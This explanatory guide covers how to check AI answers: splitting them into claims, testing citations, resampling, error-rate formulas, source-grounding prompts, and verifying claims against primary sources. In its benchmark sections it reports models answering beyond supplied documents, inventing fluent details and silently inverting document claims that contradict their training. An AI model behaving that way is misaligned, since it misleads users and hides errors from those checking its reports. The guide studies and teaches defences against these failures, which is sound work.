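# Checking AI answers with supplied documents, outside sources and expert reviewers

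## What it means to check an AI answer

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The text reads equally well whether or not it is true, so careful reading is seldom enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who rely on these answers in medicine, law or research need external verification, which means checking a statement against evidence that the model did not produce, such as a document, a measurement, a calculation or a qualified person's judgment.

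A model's stated confidence is not a substitute for checking its answer. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked models from four open families how confident they were in their answers. Stated confidence was highest for plausible fabrications, such as details of a syndrome with a made-up name. When a correct answer was paired with a wrong one, the correct answer had the higher stated confidence only 28% to 36% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stronger models may well do better, but Mason and Anand also make an argument that does not depend on the model. If someone asks what a Dr Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay in a 2021 study, a model can return the same fluent paragraph whether or not the study exists, so nobody can tell from the paragraph whether it does. Searching a journal index might settle the question in a minute.

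### Splitting an answer into claims

A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that can be true or false by itself. Most answers contain several, and they need different kinds of evidence. Suppose a woman with liver disease takes two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day and asks an AI whether that is too much. It replies: "The leaflet gives a maximum of 4,000 mg in 24 hours. Your tablets come to 4,000 mg, so you are at the limit but not over it. Because of your liver disease you should halve the dose."

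| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The leaflet's maximum is 4,000 mg in 24 hours. | A source: the leaflet |
| Eight tablets of 500 mg come to 4,000 mg. | A calculation: 8 × 500 |
| She is at the limit but not over it. | Both claims above, plus a list of everything else she takes |
| With her liver disease, she should halve the dose. | Specialist judgement: a doctor or pharmacist who knows her case |

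The claim that she is at the limit is the easiest to accept without checking, because a checker who has just confirmed the two numbers feels the work is done. The claim is false if she also takes a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) gives a similar case from machine learning. An AI agent reports that its method scores 58.1 on a test, up from 52.3 for the older method, a gain of 5.8 points. Both scores are right, but they come from different versions of the test data, so the comparison is invalid. A reviewer who reruns the new method gets 58.1 again and misses the flaw.

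Splitting can also change a claim's meaning. "If you have liver disease, you should halve the dose" becomes much worse advice if the condition is removed. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes Claimify, a program that guards against this by reading each sentence together with its neighbours. It also drops content that can't be verified, keeping only the verifiable part of a sentence that contains both kinds.

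Once the claims are listed, they can be counted to give a score. *FActScore* (2023) introduced one for long texts, the share of their "atomic facts" that a chosen knowledge source supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025) spells out the assumptions behind it, including that every fact matters equally and that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute. Neither assumption holds for the paracetamol reply. With three of its four claims supported, the reply would score 75%, even if the unsupported claim put the woman in hospital. A reply that never mentioned her liver could score 100%, because the score doesn't count omissions.

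### Existence, relevance, support and truth

When an answer cites a source, a checker can ask whether the source exists, whether it is on the subject, whether it supports the claim, meaning that it contains the same statement, and whether the claim is true. People often assume that a yes to one of these questions means a yes to the rest.

A checker can open the link to see whether the source exists, and can usually tell from a glance at the page whether it is relevant. Checking whether the source supports the claim takes longer, because the checker has to find the passage and compare the numbers, dates and qualifications. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure for human annotators to make this comparison, called Attributable to Identified Sources. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues,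 2026) tested existence, relevance and support separately. It found that for leading models, over 94% of links worked, but the cited page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases.

Onweller and colleagues call their hardest test "Fact Check", a name that can mislead because the test compares a claim only with the page that the answer cites. A false claim therefore passes if the page contains the same falsehood. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented microscopic bees that power computers as fact and cited an April Fool's article. The article existed, was about the bees, and supported the claim. A true claim may also carry a dead link, in which case the checker learns that the citation is faulty but not whether the claim is true.

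Whether a source is adequate for the user is a separate question from whether it supports the answer or whether the answer is true, and it matters a good deal in medicine. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, discusses whether a source's date, study design and population make it adequate for the user's context and for what the user means to do. A leaflet written for healthy adults supports the figure of 4,000 mg, but it is a poor guide for someone with liver disease.

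### Why some answers are cheap to check

Suppose a model outputs 8051 = 83 × 97. A reader can check this with one multiplication. 83 × 100 is 8300, and subtracting 83 × 3, which is 249, leaves 8051. Finding the factors takes more work, because someone who tries the prime numbers in order, starting from 2, reaches 83 on the twenty-third attempt. The reader does not need to trust the model or know how it found the factors.

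Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives examples of this gap between solving and checking. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, because it means doing the addition again. Other ideas take longer to check than to propose. Anyone can suggest in a second that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for them.

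A patient's recovery usually can't show whether a model was right to recommend one drug over another, because she might have recovered on the other drug, or on neither. Checking the recommendation requires trials that compare groups of patients, and then a judgement about whether this patient, with her age and other illnesses, is enough like the people in the trials. The trial results are documented, but that judgement mostly isn't. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* that when a model weighs conflicting evidence or applies judgement, there is no source to check its reasoning against. This is a little too strong for medicine, where clinical guidelines record a good deal of expert judgement. But guidelines cover typical patients, so recommendations for untypical patients are still hard to check.

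Some of the work of checking can also be done in advance. Wei points out that anyone with an answer key can mark a hard mathematics problem, and a good set of tests makes a computer program similarly easy to check, but someone has to prepare the key or the tests first. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists other easy checks: running the code, using a calculator, passing a proof to a proof checker such as Lean (a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules), and clicking a link, although this shows only that the page exists.

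Qian and Ge divide the work of checking an answer into three parts: putting the answer in a checkable form, doing the check, and finding out how far to trust the check. Their machine-learning case shows why the first part can be worth doing. If the agent's report lists which data each score is based on, a reviewer can spot the mismatch in about three seconds, by their illustrative figures. Rerunning the method would take about 40 minutes on a graphics processor and would not reveal the mismatch.

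### Asking the model again

The easiest check is to ask the same model the same question again and see whether the answer changes. This catches some errors because models usually choose their words partly at random, so an uncertain answer tends to vary between runs. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability *q* each time, the chance that five further runs all repeat it is *q*⁵. That chance is 3% when *q* = 0.5, so the further runs almost certainly expose the error, but it is 95% when *q* = 0.99, so they usually miss it.

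In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeated sampling exposes errors that a model makes consistently. They drew fifteen further samples for each wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if all fifteen meant the same as the original. They then applied a standard detector that measures how much the samples vary in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong, the detector scored between 0.82 and 0.92 when the errors varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were self-consistent. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors, while the number of self-consistent ones stayed level or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, repetition will become less useful as models improve, because a growing share of their errors will be self-consistent.

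The likely reason is that a mistake learned in training recurs in every sample, as Liu and colleagues say. Reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models now write out before they answer, seems to add to the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off, keeping everything else the same, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The figure rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so this result is not an argument against using it.

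Whether a different model would do better depends on how often it makes the same error, and two studies report very different rates. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model made the same self-consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Much of the gap between the 9.6% and the 87% probably comes from the kind of question. An exam question has a few wrong options, often including a tempting one, while an open question has many more possible wrong answers. The 87% also counts only models that answered wrongly, while the 9.6% includes cases where the second model answered correctly.

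Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general relation. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. Then the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%. Both will accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, but 5% if the first also accepts every false claim that the second accepts. In tests on fifteen open models, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. Picking the second model from a different family made the errors less correlated but barely changed how many false claims both accepted. A second model is worth asking, but its agreement is weak evidence until someone has measured how often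 the two accept the same false claims.

### How many errors remain

Any check, whether by a person or a program, lets some wrong answers through and flags some right ones. Three numbers determine how often each mistake happens. The prior error rate *e* is the share of answers that are wrong before the check. The catch rate *c* is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of right answers that it flags.

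Take 1,000 answers with *e* = 20%, *c* = 50% and *f* = 10%. Of the 200 wrong answers, the check flags 100 and lets 100 through. Of the 800 right ones, it flags 80 and lets 720 through. The user accepts 820 answers, of which 100 are wrong, or about 12%. In general, wrong answers get through at the rate *e*(1 − *c*) and right ones at the rate (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*), so the share of accepted answers that are still wrong is

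*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

A check that catches half the errors thus lowers the error rate from 20% to 12%. The rate doesn't fall to 10% because the 100 remaining wrong answers are a share of the 820 accepted answers, not the original 1,000. Raising the catch rate to 90% would bring the error rate below 3%. The model's own error rate matters just as much. With *e* = 50%, the original check leaves 36% of accepted answers wrong. If *c* equals *f*, the terms cancel and the error rate among accepted answers is still *e*. Even a check that catches 80% of errors is no better than discarding answers at random if its false-alarm rate is also 80%.

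*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports runs that put graduate-level science questions to gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, fifty times each. The most common answer was wrong in 52% of cases overall. Accepting that answer only when at least 80% of the runs agreed on it passed 77% of cases, and 48% of those were still wrong. Working backwards through the formula from these figures gives a catch rate of about 29% and a false-alarm rate of about 17%. A stronger model would start from a lower *e*, but nothing in the results of Tan and colleagues suggests that repetition would catch a larger share of its errors.

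A second check helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one missed. In the example with 1,000 answers, a second check with the same two rates lowers the remaining error rate from 12% to about 7% if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but leaves it at 12% if it flags exactly the same answers.

### What documents, outside sources and experts add

Supplied documents make it easy to test whether an AI answer is supported. A source-grounding prompt tells the model to answer only from those documents and to say when they do not contain the answer, so the checker mostly has to compare two texts. That comparison would not catch a misprint in the paracetamol leaflet. An outside source, such as a national drug reference, can expose the misprint, provided its compilers did not copy their figure from the leaflet. Neither text is enough to decide whether this woman should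 halve her dose. A doctor who knows her case can judge that, and may also think to ask about the cold remedy, as long as the doctor forms her own view before the model's fluent answer can sway her. The risk of deferring to the model's answer is called automation bias.

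## Writing a prompt that limits the answer to supplied documents

Suppose an online shoe shop has a model answer customers' questions from its returns policy:

> If you change your mind, you may return unworn shoes within 30 days of delivery. We will refund the price of the shoes, and you will pay the return postage. We exchange sale shoes but do not refund them.

A customer whose new shoes arrived with a split sole asks who pays to send them back. The policy doesn't answer her question, because it covers customers who change their mind and leaves out faulty shoes. The model might still reply in any of these ways:

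| Reply | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| "The policy doesn't cover faulty shoes. It only covers returns by customers who change their mind." | The policy |
| "The shop pays. Sellers have to cover the cost of returning faulty goods." | The model's memory |
| "You pay. Under the policy, 'you will pay the return postage'." | A quote without its condition |

The reply that the policy doesn't cover faulty shoes is a faithful abstention. The answer from memory may well be true where the customer lives, but nobody can confirm it from the policy. The answer that she pays is an overreaching inference. It is the hardest of the three to judge because it quotes the policy exactly but leaves out the previous sentence, which limits the rule to customers who change their mind.

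### The parts of the prompt

The source-grounding prompt below is meant to make the model abstain here, and answer with quotes when the policy does contain an answer. Rules 1 to 5 adapt *Reduce hallucinations*, Anthropic's current guide for users of its Claude models. Rules 6 and 7 deal with conflicts, which the guide leaves out.

> Answer only from the documents below, not from anything else you know. If they do not contain the answer, write "The documents do not answer this" and name the closest thing they cover. Before answering, copy out word for word the sentences that bear on the question, with any conditions and exceptions, and number them. If there are none, write "No relevant quotes". Answer from those quotes alone, and after each claim give the number of the quote that supports it. Then check the answer and replace every claim that no quote supports with "(removed)". If two documents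 disagree, quote both, with their titles and dates, and do not choose between them. If you think a document is wrong, report its content unchanged and put your doubt in a separate note at the end.

Rule 1 is meant to prevent answers from memory, such as the one about sellers' duties. It can't stop the model from using its memory entirely, because the model needs much of the same knowledge to understand the policy.

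Rule 2 is meant to prevent over-answering, which means giving an answer that the supplied documents do not contain. Anthropic advises users to explicitly permit the model to admit uncertainty and claims that this "can drastically reduce false information", but gives no figures. The fixed sentence makes abstentions easy to count. Having the model name the closest passage helps a reader notice when it has overlooked something.

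Rule 3 is meant to prevent loose paraphrase. Anthropic recommends it for documents of more than 20,000 tokens, roughly 15,000 English words, but it is also useful for short ones because it gives the checker quotes to search for. The quotes need to come first to shape the answer, because a model writes from start to finish and can use later quotes only to justify what it has already written. The request for conditions and exceptions covers cases like the split sole, where one sentence limits the next.

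Rule 4 makes it easy to spot claims that no quote supports. Anthropic publishes a sample prompt of this kind, in which a user supplies Matterport's annual report and asks whether the company is doing well. The sample answer cites numbered quotes for rising revenue, falling gross profit and customer retention. Its last sentence concludes that the company is doing relatively well, but has no number. None of the quotes contains that conclusion, so a reader can tell that it is the model's own judgement.

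Rule 5 catches unsupported claims added during drafting. In Anthropic's example, a model drafts a press release from product briefs, looks for a quote to support each claim, and replaces any claim that lacks one with empty brackets. The brackets are worth keeping because they show the reader where the draft went beyond the documents. But the same model does the reviewing, so a misreading that it makes every time will probably remain, just as it does when you ask the question again.

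Rule 6 matters when, for example, the shop supplies two versions of its policy, one allowing 30 days for returns and the other 14. Without the rule, the model may pick one and never mention the other. A user who knows which version applies should say so in the prompt ("the 2026 policy replaces the 2024 one"). Rule 6 is based more on reasoning than on measurement. Rule 7 has better evidence, from an experiment described below.

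### Testing the quotes with a text search

A checker can test a quote by pasting it into the document viewer's search box. A search of the shop's policy finds "You will pay the return postage" but not "You will pay return postage on all orders". The model changed the wording of the second quote, which also removed the condition.

A search for a quote can fail even when the model copied it correctly. Line breaks, words hyphenated across lines and curly quotation marks can all prevent a match, and a scanned page may contain no searchable text. Searching for five or six words from the middle of the quote usually shows whether it is there. If there are many quotes, a program can check them. In Python, the expression `" ".join(quote.split()) in " ".join(document.split())` is true if the quote appears in the document, wherever the lines break.

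A search can show that a quote appears in the documents, but not that it supports the claim. The reply telling the customer to pay passes the search. So does an answer that promises a refund on sale shoes and quotes "We will refund the price of the shoes", although the next sentence in the document rules that refund out. The checker therefore needs to read the sentences before and after each match. Claims without a quote need a separate check because there is nothing to search for.

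Software can also prevent the model from altering quotes. The software developer Simon Willison describes a design by Matt Yeung called Deterministic Quoting, in which software copies the quotation straight from the source document.

### What the Citations feature guarantees

Anthropic offers developers a version of this idea called Citations. According to its launch announcement (Anthropic, 2025), the feature first splits the supplied documents into sentences, or uses pieces the developer has prepared. The model then writes an answer with references to those pieces. Software turns each reference into a location, such as a page number or a range of characters, and extracts the cited text from the document.

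Because of that last step, citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Citations*. A developer who uses the feature doesn't need to search for invented quotes. Endex, a company that builds AI tools for financial firms, told Anthropic that its "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%.

The feature guarantees only that the cited passage exists, not that it supports the claim. It would split the policy into three sentences, and the reply that the customer must pay could carry a valid pointer to the second, even though the condition that makes the reply wrong is in the first. Anthropic reports better citations than prompting gives, with recall up to 15% higher in its own tests, but that is an average improvement and doesn't guarantee that any particular claim is supported.

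The feature also doesn't guarantee that every claim has a citation. Anthropic warns that a response may contain few or no citations if the prompt asks for only JSON, a data format that programs read. An older version of the documentation, from the time of Claude 3.7, lists material that the model could read but not cite, including document titles and background notes supplied by the developer. Images and scanned pages without extractable text could not be cited either. A missing citation can therefore have causes other than the model making the claim up.

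### How often models answer without evidence

Even with rules 1 and 2 in place, models often answer when they should abstain. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, measured how often this happens using PFaithBench, a test that asks a model each question twice. The first supplied text contains the answer, and the second is nearly the same but lacks the key information. One question asks what year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The full text mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", and the altered text stops after "education".

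A faithful model answers "1852" the first time and "I don't know" the second. Zhang and colleagues define three rates for the ways in which models depart from this:

- Over-answering is the share of questions with insufficient text that the model answers anyway, rightly or wrongly.
- Over-abstention is the share of questions with sufficient text that the model declines to answer.
- Leakage is the share of questions with insufficient text that the model answers correctly, presumably from memory.

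A model that replies "1852" to the altered text is right about Massachusetts, but its answer counts toward both over-answering and leakage. The definition is strict because someone who has only the altered text can't tell a correct memory from an invented date, and most of the unsupported answers were wrong. On average, the Gemma models, a family of open models from Google, answered 36% of the questions that had insufficient text and got 9% right.

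Zhang and colleagues tested 39 open models, released up to April 2026, on 3,344 pairs of texts. They counted a model with reasoning switched on and the same model with it off as two. They told every model to use only the supplied text and to reply "I don't know" if it was insufficient, so the errors are those that remain after prompting. Nearly nine in ten models answered when the text was insufficient more often than they replied "I don't know" when it was sufficient.

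Gemma-4-31B was one of the better models, with 23.0% over-answering and 7.5% over-abstention. Suppose a user asks it 100 questions, of which the documents answer 70. On average it will give unsupported answers to 0.23 × 30, or about 7, of the unanswerable questions and needlessly decline 0.075 × 70, or about 5, of the answerable ones. The user sees about 72 answers, and roughly one in ten has no basis in the documents. That proportion depends heavily on how many of the questions the documents can answer:

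| Answerable questions out of 100 | Unsupported answers | Needless refusals | Unsupported share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 | 7 | 3% |
| 70 | 7 | 5 | 10% |
| 30 | 16 | 2 | 37% |

So the same model and prompt can do well on a complete set of documents and badly on an incomplete one. The figures also leave out answers that misread a text containing the right information, and these errors would add to the total. However, the figures may overstate errors for documents that are plainly about something else, because the altered texts were designed to be near misses and a model may abstain more readily when the mismatch is obvious.

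Questions that need two passages are riskier than average. When Zhang and colleagues removed one of the required passages, Gemma-4-31B still answered 39% of these questions, compared with 16% to 20% for the other kinds of question. For example, a customer might ask whether she can get a refund on sale shoes that arrived late, when the rules on sales and deliveries are in separate documents.

Switching on reasoning increased over-answering in ten of the twelve pairs of models that differed only in this setting. For Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, it rose from 28% to 57%, while for Qwen3.5-9B it fell from 32% to 17%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause, because it commonly rewards correct answers and treats an appropriate "I don't know" as a mistake. That would encourage a model to attempt an answer whatever the text contains.

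Their training experiments fit this explanation. They trained three small models to answer or abstain, using different mixtures of sufficient and insufficient texts. The two Llama models answered practically everything when trained only on sufficient texts. When trained only on insufficient texts, none of the three models ever both answered correctly and abstained correctly on the same pair. An even mixture worked best. This is little help to someone who can only write prompts, but it suggests the next version of a model could behave quite differently under the same prompt.

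Users can measure the error rates for their own documents. They might write 20 questions that the documents answer and 20 that they don't, run all 40 through the prompt, and count the errors of each kind. A sample this small reveals only large problems. A model that answers 14% of the questions the documents don't cover still has a 5% chance of making no such error in 20 tries.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

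In the tests described so far, the text lacked the answer. A harder case is a text whose answer contradicts the model's training. ClashEval (2024) tested models on documents that conflicted with what they had learned in training, and FaithEval (2025) included texts that lack the answer, contradict themselves or contradict the facts. Joren and colleagues' work on "sufficient context" (2025) examined whether a text contains enough information to answer the question. These studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models have changed and because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, such benchmarks usually ask different questions under each condition, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the text from the difficulty of the question.

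PFaithBench includes a set of questions that each come with two texts, one true and one fictional, either of which is enough to answer the question. With the true text, Gemma-4-31B gave the text's answer 85% of the time, declined 9% of the time and gave some other answer 6% of the time. With the fictional text, it gave the text's answer 42% of the time, declined 13% of the time and gave some other answer 45% of the time. Many of those other answers probably came from memory, despite the prompt's instruction to use only the text.

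Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied this problem in summaries. Their dataset, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of documents, each written like a report on a large study. The two documents in a pair are the same except for the main claim. In one pair, for example, the study in the first document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, which agrees with what models learn in training, while the study in the second concludes that they should sleep on their stomachs. Each model had to summarise each document in one sentence. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer.

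The main measure is the gap between how often a model summarizes claims faithfully when they match its beliefs and how often it does so when they conflict with them. Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 models, including versions of the same model from different stages of training, and found a gap in all of them, from 4 to 32 percentage points. The gap tended to be larger in more capable models. Llama-3.1-8B's summaries were faithful for 97% of claims that matched its beliefs and 90% of claims that conflicted with them, while the figures for the 70B version were 96% and 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had the largest gap, with 99% and 67%.

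Some failures in summaries are much easier to notice than others. A refusal is obvious. Hedging, where "confirmed" becomes "claims", is visible to someone who compares the two texts. The worst is silent inversion, where the summary states the opposite of the document's conclusion with no indication of the change. On false claims about health, science and social groups, Claude Sonnet refused 47% of the time and silently inverted the claim only 1% of the time. Tulu-3-70B, an open research model, inverted 47% of them, up from 6% before the training stage that teaches models which of two responses people prefer.

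Silently correcting a document defeats the purpose of checking against it. Suppose the paracetamol leaflet has a misprint and gives the daily maximum as 40,000 mg. A faithful summary repeats the figure, and a reader might notice that it is absurd. A summary that changes it to 4,000 mg without saying so hides the misprint from a reader who might have reported it. Sometimes the document is right and the model's training data is out of date, and the "correction" introduces an error.

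Zahraei and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, telling the model to report only what the document stated and to add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment." The share of disagreeable claims that the median model summarized faithfully rose by about 9 percentage points, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B gained more than 17. But a third of the fifteen models gained nothing or got worse, and Claude Sonnet's score on disagreeable claims stayed more than 20 points below its score on agreeable ones.

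Gemma-3-12B lost the most. Without the stricter instruction, it often reported an offensive claim about a social group accurately and then added a disclaimer. When the instruction banned disclaimers, the model stopped adding them, but it also stopped reporting many of the claims accurately, and its faithfulness on this kind of content fell from 87% to 61%. This is why rule 7 lets the model put doubts in a separate note instead of forbidding them. The experiment supports that choice but doesn't prove it, since Zahraei and colleagues did not test a prompt that invites a separate note.

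Asking the model to think step by step before summarising widened the gap for Llama-3.1-70B from 26 to 41 points. Asking for the conclusion "exactly as it is stated in the document" also failed, producing a gap of 45 points for Claude Sonnet, the largest in the study. A prompt that requests exact quotes therefore doesn't remove the need to search the document for them. Searching is a good check here because a sentence that the model has inverted won't be in the document.

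Most everyday documents probably carry less risk than these figures suggest. The gap was close to zero on contested moral, political and scientific questions, where models have no firm belief, and they are unlikely to have one about a shop's postage rules either. Zahraei and colleagues also tested 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. Between 37% and 46% of the plain one-sentence summaries were unfaithful, but nearly all the silent inversions disappeared. The most common fault became hedging, which some readers would prefer in a summary of such a post. All of these tests used one document at a time, so they don't show what happens with several, which is the situation rule 6 covers.

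### Scores on long answers

PFaithBench tests short answers and FaithConflict tests single sentences, but many users want a page or more. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen leading commercial models on longer tasks. Each prompt in the part called FACTS Grounding v2 contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a summary or an explanation, and an instruction to use only the document. Two of the fifteen models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, also judge the answers. An answer fails if any of its claims lacks support or if it avoids the request by being vague.

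Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 74%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 at 70% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62%, GPT-5.1 50% and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, 36%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the top score, 76%, according to Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter that covers AI leaderboards. These scores predate the models of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to which current model is best.

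A newer model isn't always better at keeping to a document. GPT-5.1 scored 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below its predecessor. Yet Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than that predecessor when it could search the web and 35% fewer when it answered from memory, so its improvements in search and recall evidently didn't help it keep to a document.

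A score of 74% can mean that nearly all claims are supported, because a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. If an answer contains *n* claims and each has the same independent probability *g* of being supported, the whole answer passes with probability *gⁿ*. For 20 claims and *g* = 98.5%, that is 74%. About one claim in 67 would be unsupported, and about a quarter of the answers would contain at least one such claim.

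The judges also make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 answers. Based on their figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49% of the answers containing unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound ones, while GPT-5 caught 68% and wrongly flagged 27%. If those rates held on the leaderboard, a model whose answers were all fully supported would score only about 78%, not far above the best actual scores. The rates may well differ between models, so correcting the scores this way would be rash, but a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better. The judges are also among the top three models in the original ranking. Models tend to favour their own output, although using two judges reduces that effect.

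### Faithful answers that are false or incomplete

An answer can pass every test in this section and still be wrong, because the tests all compare it with the supplied documents, which may be outdated. Suppose a shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14 last month, but nobody replaced the policy file. When a customer asks how long she has to return shoes she doesn't like, the model follows the prompt perfectly and replies that she has 30 days, with an exact quote and a valid citation.

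Rule 1 makes this kind of error slightly harder to notice because it stops the model from using knowledge that might have exposed it. Rule 7 partly offsets this by allowing the model to add a note. But the model can only flag a possible error on a subject covered in its training data, which is unlikely to include one shop's returns period.

A faithful reply can also be unhelpful because a document is missing. The shop might have a separate page that promises free return postage on faulty goods. If nobody supplied that page, the customer with the split sole won't get the answer she needs. It helps if the abstention refers only to the documents. "The policy doesn't cover faulty shoes" leaves her free to look elsewhere, whereas "There is no free return for faulty shoes" would be false.

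An answer can also leave out things the documents contain. An AI asked to summarise the advantages and disadvantages of wind power might reply that it is clean and renewable but has some challenges. Cheng and colleagues use an answer like this to show that a response can be fully grounded and still useless. Rules 4 and 5 encourage such answers, because the safest way to avoid an unsupported claim is to make fewer claims. To find an omission, a checker has to read the documents and look for what the answer left out, which takes longer than following the citations back.

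An answer limited to supplied documents depends heavily on whoever chooses them. That person has to know which version of a document is current, which other documents are relevant and whether they apply to the case at hand. This can take as much knowledge of the subject as answering the question would.

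## Checking claims against outside sources

A supplied document may be outdated or wrong, and many questions come with no document at all. A checker then has to look for evidence elsewhere, in a library, a specialist database or on the web. This procedure works for most factual claims:

1. List the claims in the answer.
2. Rank them by the harm an error would do, and start with the most harmful.
3. Find the primary source for each claim without relying on the answer's own links.
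4. Read the relevant passage and the sentences around it.
5. Compare its numbers, dates and qualifications with those in the claim.
6. Record the source, the passage and the result.

The primary source is the one that first established the fact, such as the team that took a measurement or the court that decided a case.

### A worked example

Suppose a school librarian preparing a handout on web searches asks an AI how reliable Google's AI Overviews are. It replies: "A study ran 4,326 Google searches. The overviews were right 91% of the time, up from 85% a few months earlier. But the linked pages did not fully back up 56% of the right answers."

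She checks the 91% figure first, because pupils who overestimate how reliable the overviews are may act on an overview that is wrong. She can check the number of searches later. Ranking claims by the harm an error could cause works better than ranking them by how doubtful they look, because a fluent answer gives few clues about which of its claims are wrong.

The AI's own links can show whether the cited pages support its answer, but they are a poor way to check whether the answer is true, because they may lead back to the page where the AI picked up a mistake. A separate search also tends to turn up different pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that nearly 30% of the domains cited in the overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same search.

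The librarian searches for the figures and finds news articles, including The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Like the AI's answer, this article reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%. The article is about work by Oumi, an AI start-up, so she looks for Oumi's own account and finds a post by Webb (2026), *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. In that post, 37% and 56% are shares of all the overviews compared, including the wrong ones. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. If she had stopped at the news article, she would have marked the claim as correct.

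The 85% is harder to trace. Ortiz, in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% across the same 4,326 searches, but the 85% does not appear in Webb's post. The librarian's record might look like this:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The overviews were right 91% of the time. | Supported by Webb, but only for the 1,609 overviews that Oumi could assess |
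| The linked pages did not fully back up 56% of the right answers. | Wrong: it was 56% of all answers in a comparison of 158 searches |
| Accuracy was 85% a few months earlier. | Reported by Ortiz, not found in Oumi's account |
| The study ran 4,326 searches. | Reported by Ortiz, but the 91% covers fewer |

The record should keep "wrong" separate from "not found". The librarian has evidence against the 56% claim, but she just couldn't trace the 85% claim, which may still be right. Noting when she opened each page also helps, because web pages change.

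Small differences between a claim and its source are easy to miss. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars, but the source that mentioned 10:30 was about the 2025 ceremony. In both cases, a reader who searched the page for the subject or the number would have found a match.

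### When two pages count as one source

If two news sites repeat a battery life of 20 hours from the manufacturer's press release, they count as one source. The second site adds evidence that the company made the claim, but not that the claim is true. To test the claim itself, the checker needs a measurement from someone who timed the battery.

If each source has a 10% chance of being wrong about a fact, two sources that investigated it separately will both be wrong only 1% of the time. Two that copied the same press release will both be wrong 10% of the time, as will two AI models that share their errors.

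In the coverage of Oumi's study, for example, Ortiz, The Decoder and Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, all report figures from one set of measurements. Chandler's new figure of 616.4 million inaccurate answers a day also depends on that study. It is calculated from Oumi's 9% error rate, 5 trillion searches a year and an assumption that half of all searches produce an overview. Xu and colleagues got an overview for only 13.7% of the trending searches they ran, a rate that would reduce Chandler's result to about 170 million. But trending searches are not typical, since half of those they ran were about sports, so the better conclusion is that nobody outside Google knows the daily number.

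Copied pages often share unusual wording, quotations or an oddly precise figure. The quickest test is to look for an attribution such as "according to" and trace it back to the original source. If two pages trace back to the same source, they count as one source.

### Google's objections to the Oumi study

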